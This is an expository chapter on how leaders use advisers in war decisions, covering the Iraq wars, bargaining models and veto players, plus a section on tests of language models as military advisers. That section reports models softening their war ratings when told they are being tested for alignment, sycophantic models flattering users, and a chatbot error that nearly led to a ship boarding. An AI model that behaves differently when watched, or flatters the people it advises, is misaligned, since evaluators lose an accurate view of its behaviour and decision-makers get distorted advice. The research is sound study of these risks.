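To apply any of this, a leader has to know which way her advisers lean. Political scientists long assumed that she could guess from their jobs, with diplomats favouring diplomacy and defence officials favouring force. The political scientist Robert Schub tested this assumption using 61 occasions from Eisenhower's presidency through Carter's when American leaders considered using force. He collected 5,404 statements that 176 people made in memos to the president or in meetings he attended. He trained a program on 475 hand-coded passages to classify texts by whether they dealt with the enemy's military strength or its politics, such as the unity of its government and its will to fight. He measured uncertainty by counting words like "possibility", and he coded by hand which department had favoured the more aggressive policy.

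State Department officials talked more about politics and expressed more uncertainty than other advisers did, but they were as likely as civilian defence officials to favour the more aggressive option. A leader therefore cannot infer an adviser's bias from his department. If she excludes a department, she loses political information that the others seldom provide, and may also become overconfident. Schub compared the departments only with each other, so both could have been more hawkish than the president or the public. Presidents also choose their advisers, and may have filled both departments with people who shared their views.

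### Advice on Iraq in 1991 and 2003

*No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) compares the two American wars against Iraq because many of the same people advised both presidents. Dick Cheney was defence secretary in 1991 and vice president in 2003. Colin Powell was the most senior military officer in the first war and secretary of state before the second. George H. W. Bush had run the CIA and served as ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China and vice president. His son, George W. Bush, had almost no experience of foreign policy.

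Saunders argues that experienced advisers cannot make up for an inexperienced leader. An experienced leader notices what a proposal leaves out, and advisers who expect informed questions check their work beforehand. An inexperienced leader cannot become an expert during a briefing, so his advisers in effect make the policy. He is also more likely to sideline a famous adviser who disagrees with him, because open disagreement draws attention to his inexperience.

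In October 1990, George H. W. Bush asked for a briefing on attacking Iraqi forces. Cheney and Powell questioned the planners first, and Cheney concluded that an attack with the troops then in place would be very risky. He made sure the president heard this, and Bush reached a similar view after asking many questions himself. In March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, George W. Bush asked General Tommy Franks about plans for governing Iraq after the war. Franks said there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns. Bush seemed satisfied and asked little more.

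People still dispute whether the advisers misled George W. Bush or gave him what he wanted. Donald Rumsfeld's conduct as defence secretary supports the first view. He controlled the planning for the occupation of Iraq and wanted to show that a small force could win. Nobody seriously tested his optimistic assumptions. The journalist James Fallows spent months interviewing people about the planning and never heard anyone say that a step was taken because the president wanted it.

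But on another view, the advisers had learned what Bush would reward. He had opposed "nation building" before he took office, and he appointed people who agreed. A senior official told another journalist, George Packer, that people who brought the president bad news did not keep pressing it. When Bush spoke privately to Powell in January 2003, he told him "I want you with me," asking for his support rather than his assessment.

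Neither account fully explains the mistake about Iraq's weapons. Before the war, American intelligence agencies and several foreign services judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the American agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no sign that political pressure had changed those judgements, although analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. The commission was not authorised to examine how politicians used the intelligence, so it did not rule out that they had exaggerated it.

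Different failures probably affected different parts of the decision. The belief in the weapons was largely a shared error, while the neglect of the occupation owed more to Rumsfeld's aims and the president's known dislike of nation building. Saunders thinks a more thorough look at the risks of a small invasion force might have prevented the war. Bush faced re-election about eighteen months later, so he had good reason to want an accurate forecast and is unlikely to have knowingly chosen to be deceived, but he could still have discouraged his advisers from telling him the truth.

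Saunders acknowledges that the comparison between father and son is imperfect. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the two wars and may have changed what any president would have risked. The aims also differed, since expelling an army from Kuwait required no plan for governing Iraq. The younger Bush's later behaviour gives her argument some support. By 2007 he was questioning his advisers much more closely, and he overruled several of them to send more troops to Iraq. But the war was going badly by then, which would have made even an inexperienced president suspicious of his advisers.

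Powell's role also shows a weakness in Calvert's argument. The administration sent him to make the case for war at the United Nations, and his known doubts made his support more persuasive. Listeners should take notice when evidence convinces a sceptic to endorse a war. But Powell had promised his support at the president's personal request, so his endorsement deserved less weight than it seemed to.

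### Three faults that need different remedies

An adviser with his own preference, a flatterer and an honest adviser who is wrong may all give the same bad advice. A hawk with his own reasons for wanting war will argue for it whatever the leader thinks, but she can choose someone closer to her own views or also listen to a dove. A flatterer has no such reasons and repeats what she already believes. She has to keep her opinion to herself until he has given his, and must not punish people who disagree, since replacing him with another loyal supporter will not help.

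Loyal and candid advisers can still mislead a leader if they all rely on the same bad evidence. Suppose five analysts are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If all five rely on one informant, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, although their agreement looks just as impressive. Five copies of one AI model could give the same false reassurance, whatever leanings tests find in such models. The remedy is evidence from a different source, or an analyst whose job is to trace each claim to its origin.

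A leader could distinguish flattery, hawkish or dovish bias, and shared error by putting the same question to comparable groups of advisers after giving each group a different impression of her own view. Flatterers would change their answers to match the impression. A hawk would give the same answer regardless of the impression, but a dove with the same evidence would disagree with him. If the advisers shared an error, they would all give the same answer, whatever impression they had been given.

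### Competing advisers, proof and rewards for accuracy

In the cheap-talk model, a second adviser with the opposite bias helps. Suppose the leader consults a hawk and a dove separately, with biases of 0.1 and −0.1. In one equilibrium, the hawk reports whether the enemy's weakness is below 0.2 and the dove reports whether it is above 0.8. The leader's average loss is then 0.019, compared with 0.031 when she consults only the hawk. Even two hawks can be induced to report honestly if she always believes the more cautious report, because neither can raise her demand by exaggerating alone and neither wants to lower it. But this fails if the hawks agree beforehand to exaggerate together, which they have a strong incentive to do.

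However, a leader may sometimes do better with fewer advisers. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to stop consulting the aligned one, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she eventually replaces the informed adviser.

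Proof changes the problem more radically. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the leader knows that the hawk has proof of the enemy's exact weakness. If the proof showed a weakness of 0.9, he would share it, because he wants her to demand more. If he stays silent, she therefore infers that the enemy is stronger than that. A hawk with proof of 0.8 then has a reason to share it too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower value, until she takes silence to mean that the enemy is as strong as possible. This reasoning fails if the hawk might have no proof, because he could then be silent simply because he has nothing to show. This is often true of an enemy's will to fight, because satellites cannot photograph it.

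A leader can also gather her own evidence, but *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a decision-maker's independent information can make an expert's report less informative. Part of what the leader learns then replaces what her adviser would have told her.

Rewards for accuracy reduce the adviser's effective bias. If he cares about the leader's loss as much as his own, perhaps because she will dismiss him for bad advice, his bias of 0.1 has the same effect as a bias of 0.05. He can then draw two lines instead of one, and her average loss falls by about half, to 0.016. But finding out who was right is difficult. A war tests the claim that the enemy was weak, but if the leader heeds a warning and backs down, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was justified. An adviser who fears being proved wrong will therefore tend to advise caution. If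 the leader punishes him only for errors that the other advisers didn't make, he will repeat the consensus, and shared errors will be harder to find.

The broadest evidence on competition between real advisers comes from Jost's *Bureaucracies at War*. Jost calculates that since the Second World War, states have fallen short of their goals in over half of the international crises they started. He attributes much of this to the rules for how diplomats, soldiers and spies inform the leader. In *integrated* institutions, they advise her together and can check one another's claims. In *siloed* ones, each department reports to her but cannot see what the others say. *Fragmented* institutions largely keep officials out of the decision, so officials have little reason to gather information for it. Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and found that states with integrated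 ones more often achieved their goals in crises.

The leader in the example of the two hawks should still keep them apart, because both knew the whole truth and had nothing to learn from each other. Schub's evidence suggests that real departments know different things, so letting them talk allows a diplomat to point out what a general has missed, though it also gives them a chance to collude. Pakistan's 1999 incursion at Kargil, in Indian-held Kashmir, shows the danger of keeping departments apart. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif believed that it would provoke no strong diplomatic response. According to Jost, Pakistan's diplomats knew otherwise, but the country's institutions kept their knowledge out of the decision.

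Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, finds Jost's argument convincing but doubts that officials always have the facts their leaders lack. Officials may be as uncertain as the leader, and a leader who receives good advice may still misread it to fit what she already believes. The statistics may also have another explanation, because Jost finds that leaders tend to choose integrated institutions when they don't feel threatened by their officials. Such leaders may do better in crises partly because they are secure and have less need to gamble on a foreign success.

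That choice also limits how far reform can go. Officials who are well informed and used to challenging one another are better placed to oppose the leader in public, or even to overthrow her. President Lyndon Johnson, who feared dissent from his officials, moved decisions about Vietnam from the National Security Council to informal Tuesday lunches. He escalated the war even though repeated wargames had indicated that escalation would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

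## What tests of language models as advisers on the use of force show

Officials can now use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft a leader's briefings. Human advisers can be hard to believe because they have departments and careers to protect. A model has neither, but researchers who have put questions about war to these models have found other reasons for caution. The plainest is that a model often gives a different answer when asked the same question again.

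### What governments use the models for

Most of the documented military use of language models is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform giving staff access to Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. By then, more than 1.7 million of its roughly three million personnel had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 State Department strategy as a sign that the models are entering diplomacy too.

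Other uses are closer to combat. The Pentagon also uses these models for classified work. It was preparing to move that work off Anthropic's systems by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software that would suggest what to strike. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed ten military and intelligence AI projects. They include a language-model interface that would combine information from many sources for Cyber Command, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026, *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır*). The Marine Corps is testing AI agents that would help small units make quick decisions when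 they lose contact with headquarters.

No language model decides whether to use force in any of these cases. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or to automate high-stakes decisions, and the company says its role is to help inform such decisions (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A person who makes the final decision may still base it on something a model got wrong.

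*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident that reportedly took place in spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and circulated it. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and found the error, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment on it. One source said the report "almost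 started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

### 151 nuclear scenarios

The ship case concerns a factual mistake. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026, tests what models recommend when they have the facts and must choose a policy. Two international relations specialists wrote its 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model must recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, making a nuclear threat or using nuclear weapons. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

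Jensen and colleagues varied which country received the advice and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order each time, giving about 380,000 answers.

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its escalation answers, and GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so in 23 per cent. The other six models fell in between. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Two of the five options were nuclear, so a model picking at random would have chosen one 40 per cent of the time.

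The models were much less consistent than these averages suggest.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five runs agreed | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

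Some differences between runs are minor, such as switching between threatening conventional force and using it. But on about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others, so the advice an official received would depend on which run they read. Such prompts produced 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers.

A model's inconsistency also lets a human adviser mislead a leader, even if the model has no agenda. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time someone asks. If an official who wants that recommendation asks five times, he has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once, and he can then show the leader only that answer.

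A model's behaviour in one kind of decision also does not predict its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini chose both "no escalation" (58 per cent of answers) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model. In the cheap-talk model, a leader can allow for a hawkish adviser's bias because she knows how large it is, but she would struggle to do so if the bias changed with the subject.

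### The acting country and the wording

Changing the country that the model was advising, in otherwise identical scenarios, produced the largest differences. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest rate. Every model chose them most often for North Korea except Claude, which chose them more often for France and Pakistan.

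Some of this may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack by a stronger neighbour. China says it will not use nuclear weapons first, and a quarter of the answers for China in a smaller, hand-checked sample mentioned that policy. But models may also have learned a caricature of North Korea from their training text, and the benchmark cannot separate the two explanations. An American planner who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move would find that it chose a nuclear option three times as often for North Korea as for the United States, and might prepare for a threat that did not exist.

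*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark of 400 foreign-policy scenarios, in which models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or Britain. Both results could hold if models associate the United States with military intervention and North Korea with nuclear threats, but nobody could have inferred the second result from the first.

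Wording had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the crisis endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers differed significantly from those it gave without the added sentences.

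### Choices without a right answer

The benchmark has no answer key because experts also disagree about such crises. It can show that GLM recommends nuclear threats more often than ERNIE, but not which gives better advice. A government that never threatened nuclear retaliation would have no nuclear deterrent, so the best rate of recommending such threats is probably not zero. No human experts answered the same questions, so the results do not establish that the models are more hawkish or less consistent than the staff officers they might assist.

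Fixed options also leave out much of what an adviser does, such as suggesting a private message to the enemy, a call to an ally or a delay to gather more information. Only one of the five options in a crisis was restraint. To check how much this mattered, Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the rest. In 28 of these 40 cases, at least one of two experts judged that the alternative the model proposed matched its most common earlier answer, so the fixed options distorted the results less than those percentages might suggest. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four more forceful. The fixed options worked least well for arms control, where all 14 alternatives proposed conditional cooperation. The finding that GLM refused to cooperate in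 72 per cent of its answers may therefore make it look more hostile to agreements than it is.

All the prompts were in English, and another researcher found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Newer versions have since replaced several of the models. An official would also rarely use a bare model like those tested, because a working tool comes with its own instructions and documents, either of which could change its advice.

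### From the first wargames to a calmer model

Worries about escalation go back to two studies from 2024. In one of them, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had five models play wargames in which eight invented countries chose from 27 possible actions each day for 14 days. Every model escalated at first, even from a neutral start, and no pattern predicted when they would escalate. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions in these wargames were still more common than escalatory ones, that violent or nuclear actions were rare, and that a 2025 study found similar results in 12 newer models.

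*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. All of these models are now old, so the two studies are mainly useful as history. But the concern remains, because no model made a concession in Payne's more recent simulation of nuclear crises.

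Elbaum and Panter argue that users can control much of this escalation without technical skill. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight countries. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, or added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

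| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but less than without the changes. On the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 with the original setup, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the instruction about de-escalation. Over ten games, the model took about six nuclear actions with the original setup and none with that instruction.

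Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain. But it may have been easy to restrain if much of its escalation came from randomness. Lowering the temperature reduces randomness by making a model's most likely answer even more likely. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat and an 80 per cent chance of recommending restraint, a temperature near zero almost eliminates the threat. If the threat has a 60 per cent chance, the same change makes it almost certain. Lowering the temperature might therefore reduce DeepSeek's scattered nuclear answers, but it could make a consistently forceful model recommend force even more often.

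The score also records how far the countries escalated, but not whether they achieved their goals. A country that gave in to every demand would score very well. Telling a model to think about de-escalation may turn it into a dovish adviser, who can also serve a leader badly. The official who writes the instructions controls the result, so one who wants a war can leave out the sentence about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature, but their experiment supports the narrower claim that a careful user can make at least one model less warlike.

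### Answers that change under test

Adding one sentence to the prompt can also make much newer models less willing to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a country's leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war. He set five features of the war to high or low: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

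The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The probability of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The shift happened mostly because success and domestic support counted for less. After adjusting for the lower ratings overall, Chupilkin found no clear increase in the weight on civilian deaths, and military deaths and economic cost also counted for less.

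A government that tests a model before buying it may therefore see a more peaceful adviser than the one its officials will use. A principal who cannot observe how an agent normally behaves has little chance of correcting it. But the result does not show that any model was trying to deceive, because the added sentence mentions human values and may have acted as a hint about what the user wanted. Chupilkin did not test the words "tested", "alignment" and "human values" separately, so his experiment does not show which explanation is right. He recommends that auditors compare a model's answers with and without obvious signs of a test.

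### What a recommendation does to a human decision

All of these tests examine only the model's answer, but the answer's effect on a decision depends on how much the reader trusts it. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts, and will board it only if the chance is above 50 per cent. She then receives a report that it is. She believes that such reports correctly flag 90 per cent of ships carrying parts and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others, so she raises her estimate to 69 per cent and orders the boarding. If a chatbot produced the report, and it flags only 60 per cent of ships carrying parts and 40 per cent of the others, her estimate should have been 27 per cent. The standard format of the report on the Chinese ship encouraged this mistake, because it gave readers no reason to trust the report less than any other.

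*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with suggestions from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI tools could make officials more credulous than no training would.

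Those participants were members of the public, and soldiers have more training and more at stake. The Patriot air-defence system suggests that these differences do not always prevent soldiers from trusting a machine too much. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A Pentagon review found that the system ran largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Language models may be harder to doubt because they can give fluent reasons for their answers. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to accept AI output without enough scrutiny, and officials said the government has no single standard for checking it (Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*).

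Models may also tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. They also rated the flattering model's answers as better and trusted it more. The experiments did not test crises between states, but a leader who became surer of her case after consulting a model would also have less reason to compromise.

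A recommendation that nobody follows can still affect a decision by changing how reasonable the other options seem. If staff officers offer a leader restraint or an air strike, the strike is the extreme option, but adding a nuclear threat suggested by a model makes the strike the middle one. People often prefer a middle option, though it is conjecture that this would sway a leader in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues raise a related worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal.

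### Conflicts of interest and plain errors

Variation between a model's runs is a problem of reliability rather than agency. Giving the model exactly the leader's goals would solve an agency problem, but the model could still recommend restraint on one run and a nuclear threat on the next. The remedy is to ask the same question many times and show the leader how the answers divide, which also makes it harder for an official to choose the answer he likes.

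Flattery is closer to an agency problem, even though a model has no career to advance, because training can reward a model for winning approval when the leader it advises needs the truth. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if people prefer to hear that they are right, training rewards agreement over accuracy. The developer may also profit from flattery, because users return to a model that agrees with them.

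A developer's choices may or may not create a principal-agent problem. OpenAI publishes its limits on military use, so a government can take them into account or buy from someone else. If a company secretly trained its model to favour policies that helped its business, it would be a biased adviser to every office that used the model. But a model's leaning can also be an accident of training that the company neither wanted nor noticed. Outsiders cannot tell from test results alone whether a leaning is deliberate, and developers do not disclose enough about their training for them to find out. The country of origin is a poor guide to a model's leaning, since the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear threats most often and ERNIE, also Chinese, chose nuclear options least often.

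Human advisers have most of these faults too. They flatter, change their minds, and carry the habits of the institutions that trained them. They also have motives that a model lacks, such as fear of dismissal, which can lead a general to attack despite the evidence. But a general may also be more careful because he will have to answer for the result and can be asked years later what he knew.

The clearest advantage of a model over a human adviser is that researchers can question it thousands of times. To expose flattery, they can vary what the same model is told about the leader's beliefs and compare its advice, whereas testing people this way would take several groups of advisers. No president could put a human adviser through 12,800 trials to learn how much weight he gives to civilian deaths. Chupilkin's results show the limit of this advantage, since a model's answers in an obvious test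 may not match those it would give an official.

### One model in many offices

A popular model can make the same mistake in hundreds of offices, whereas a human adviser's mistake usually starts in one. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that militaries may try to corrupt the data that an opponent's AI systems rely on, for instance with forged documents. A forgery that fooled one widely used model could mislead everyone who asked it about the subject.

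These offices would seem to confirm each other, like analysts who all rely on one informant. Suppose the commander's reports are as accurate as she believes, so that one of them justifies an estimate of 69 per cent. If a second office independently reached the same conclusion, she could raise her estimate to 95 per cent. But if both offices put the same intercepts into the same model, the second report adds almost nothing, and her estimate should stay at about 69 per cent. She can correct for this only if each report names the model and the evidence behind it.

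Using models from different companies helps only if their errors differ. Asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, all eight models in the benchmark advised against it in at least 99 per cent of answers, whichever country they were advising. That may be good advice, but the models learned from much of the same public text, so a government should not count their agreement as eight independent opinions.

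Rival governments might also use the same model, and whether its errors prevent a settlement can depend on whether it gives both governments the same estimate. Suppose A and B, the evenly matched countries that would each lose 0.1 by fighting over a territory, both receive the wrong estimate that A has a 65 per cent chance of winning. A will accept any share of at least 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.75, so they can still settle, although B may give up more than it needed to. If the model is instead biased towards whichever government is asking, and gives each a 65 per cent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 0.55 and no division of the territory can satisfy both.

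## Agents made of parts that must agree

Two governments that know they are evenly matched can still each insist on 55 percent of a territory if neither leader can sign a deal without the consent of someone at home who demands that much. Both leaders may want peace, but no division of the territory would get consent on both sides.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and each then takes it home, where others can accept or reject it but cannot change it without reopening the talks. A side's *win-set* is the set of all agreements that would get the necessary consent at home. A deal has to be in both sides' win-sets.

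A *veto player* is a party whose consent a side needs to change course. That consent need not be a vote. Putnam counts the consent of anyone who can stop an agreement from working, such as the Japanese military, which had a special say over a naval treaty in 1930, or unions that refuse to cooperate with spending cuts their government has promised to a lender.

In the standard example, war is worth 0.4 to each country, so the leaders could agree on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. Veto players at home reduce these options.

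| Who must accept the deal | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Settlements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two leaders | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Also a party in A who insists on 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.6 |
| Also such a party in each country | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

In the last row, the two demands add up to 1.10, but there is only 1 to divide, so the talks fail. If failed talks lead to war, the countries fight.

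A veto player might insist on 0.55 because war would bring it a private benefit of 0.15. One such player cannot prevent a settlement, since its benefit is smaller than the two countries' combined war costs of 0.2. But two of them, one on each side, have a combined benefit of 0.3, which is enough to prevent one. Private interests that would be harmless if only one country had them can therefore cause a war when both do.

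Putnam's example of win-sets (the deals each side could get approved at home) that did not overlap is the dispute between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. One side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and he thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that no deal could satisfy both. That seems too strong, because the two governments had been negotiating without a deal since the 1960s and did not go to war until Argentina invaded in 1982. Domestic opposition explains why the talks failed, but not why Argentina's military rulers decided to go to war that year.

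Divided governments are common in crises. Putnam cites research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers disagreed among themselves in half of the crises they studied. Division can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose 45 per cent of a country's voters would accept agreement X but not Y, 45 per cent would accept Y but not X, and 10 per cent would accept either. In a simple majority vote, each agreement would get 55 per cent, so the country's negotiator could win approval for either one. If 90 per cent would accept only X, she could win approval only for X. The divided country is therefore easier to deal with under majority rule, but if an agreement needed two thirds of the vote, that country would reject both X and Y.

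Opponents at home can also be allies of the other side. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a minority inside each government already favoured the policy foreigners were demanding, and that the summit helped this minority prevail. Such allies are rarer in a territorial dispute, because few people in A want B to have more land. Putnam expects hawks at home to make agreement less likely in such disputes.

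A leader who misjudges opinion at home may break a promise she meant to keep. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*. The other side may find it hard to tell this from cheating, since a leader who wants to back out can blame her parliament.

### When a constraint helps the negotiator

A veto player can help a negotiator for the same reason a hawkish delegate can. Schelling observed that American officials bargain from a firmer position when Congress has limited what they may concede. During talks on the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

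Suppose B makes a single offer, which A must accept or fight. B would offer 0.4 if only A's leader had to agree, but 0.55 if a veto player in A also had to agree. A would gain 0.15 without becoming any stronger. If A then adopted a stricter rule that raised its demand to 0.65, it would get nothing from B, which would concede at most 0.6.

Later work has tried to establish when domestic constraints help a negotiator. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models two negotiators who both face them. If one is tightly constrained and the other only slightly or moderately, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. But Tarar finds that the opposite can happen when the sides lack information.

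A real constraint can backfire. Suppose B is unsure whether A's veto player exists, and A's leader would claim to have one either way. Offering 0.55 guarantees B 0.45. Offering 0.4 gets it 0.6 if A is bluffing and a war worth 0.4 if A is not. The lower offer is better for B unless it thinks the veto player is at least 75 per cent likely to exist. At 70 per cent, B makes the lower offer and there is a 70 per cent chance of war, although a settlement of 0.55 would have satisfied everyone.

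In other models, the advantage depends on who has the veto and what the dispute is about. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, finds that a leader with a national constituency, such as an elected president, gains from a constraint, but that leaders who answer to other groups may not. According to Humphreys, negotiators benefit from dissent at home on issues where they disagree with each other, but from unity at home on issues where they agree. Mo, in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, shows that when a leader can choose whether to give someone a veto, the choice depends on what the foreign country knows and on how closely the veto player's preferences match the leader's.

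### Consent to settle and consent to fight

These veto players can all block a settlement. A veto over going to war has the opposite effect. Suppose A must either accept B's offer or fight, and A's leader values war at 0.4 but shares the decision with a second party.

| Second party | If it can veto a settlement | If it can veto a war |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk, who values war at 0.55 | A fights if offered less than 0.55 | A fights if offered less than 0.4 |
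| Dove, who values war at 0.2 | A fights if offered less than 0.4 | A fights if offered less than 0.2 |

When every party in a country must approve a settlement, the most hawkish one determines what the country demands, so giving another party a veto can only raise those demands. If they must all approve a war instead, the most dovish party determines the demands, and another veto can only lower them.

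The difference grows with the number of parties. Suppose each party's value for war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. One party alone would demand 0.45 on average. Among five parties, the highest demand averages 0.55 and the lowest 0.35. If two sides had five parties each, their demands would add up to 1.10 on average if each side needed all its parties' approval to settle, and 0.70 if each needed all its parties' approval to fight.

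Turkey's 2003 decision on Iraq is an example of a veto over war. The Turkish government had negotiated terms for American troops to invade Iraq from Turkey. In February, parliament let the United States start preparing Turkish ports and airports, which led both governments to expect that it would also approve the troops. On 1 March, more members voted for the deployment than against it, but the motion fell short of the required majority. The vote kept American ground forces from invading through Turkey, but it did not stop the war, because the United States did not need Turkey's consent to invade from elsewhere.

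A veto over war can also weaken A's bargaining position. If B knows that A's dove can block a war, B can offer A as little as 0.2.

A country may require consent both to settle and to go to war. Suppose A's hawk must approve any settlement and its leader must approve any war. If B offers 0.5, the hawk refuses to sign and the leader refuses to fight, so the dispute continues. Vetoes tend to preserve the current situation. They help keep the peace before a war starts, but during a war they can prolong the fighting, because each party whose consent is needed can hold out for better terms.

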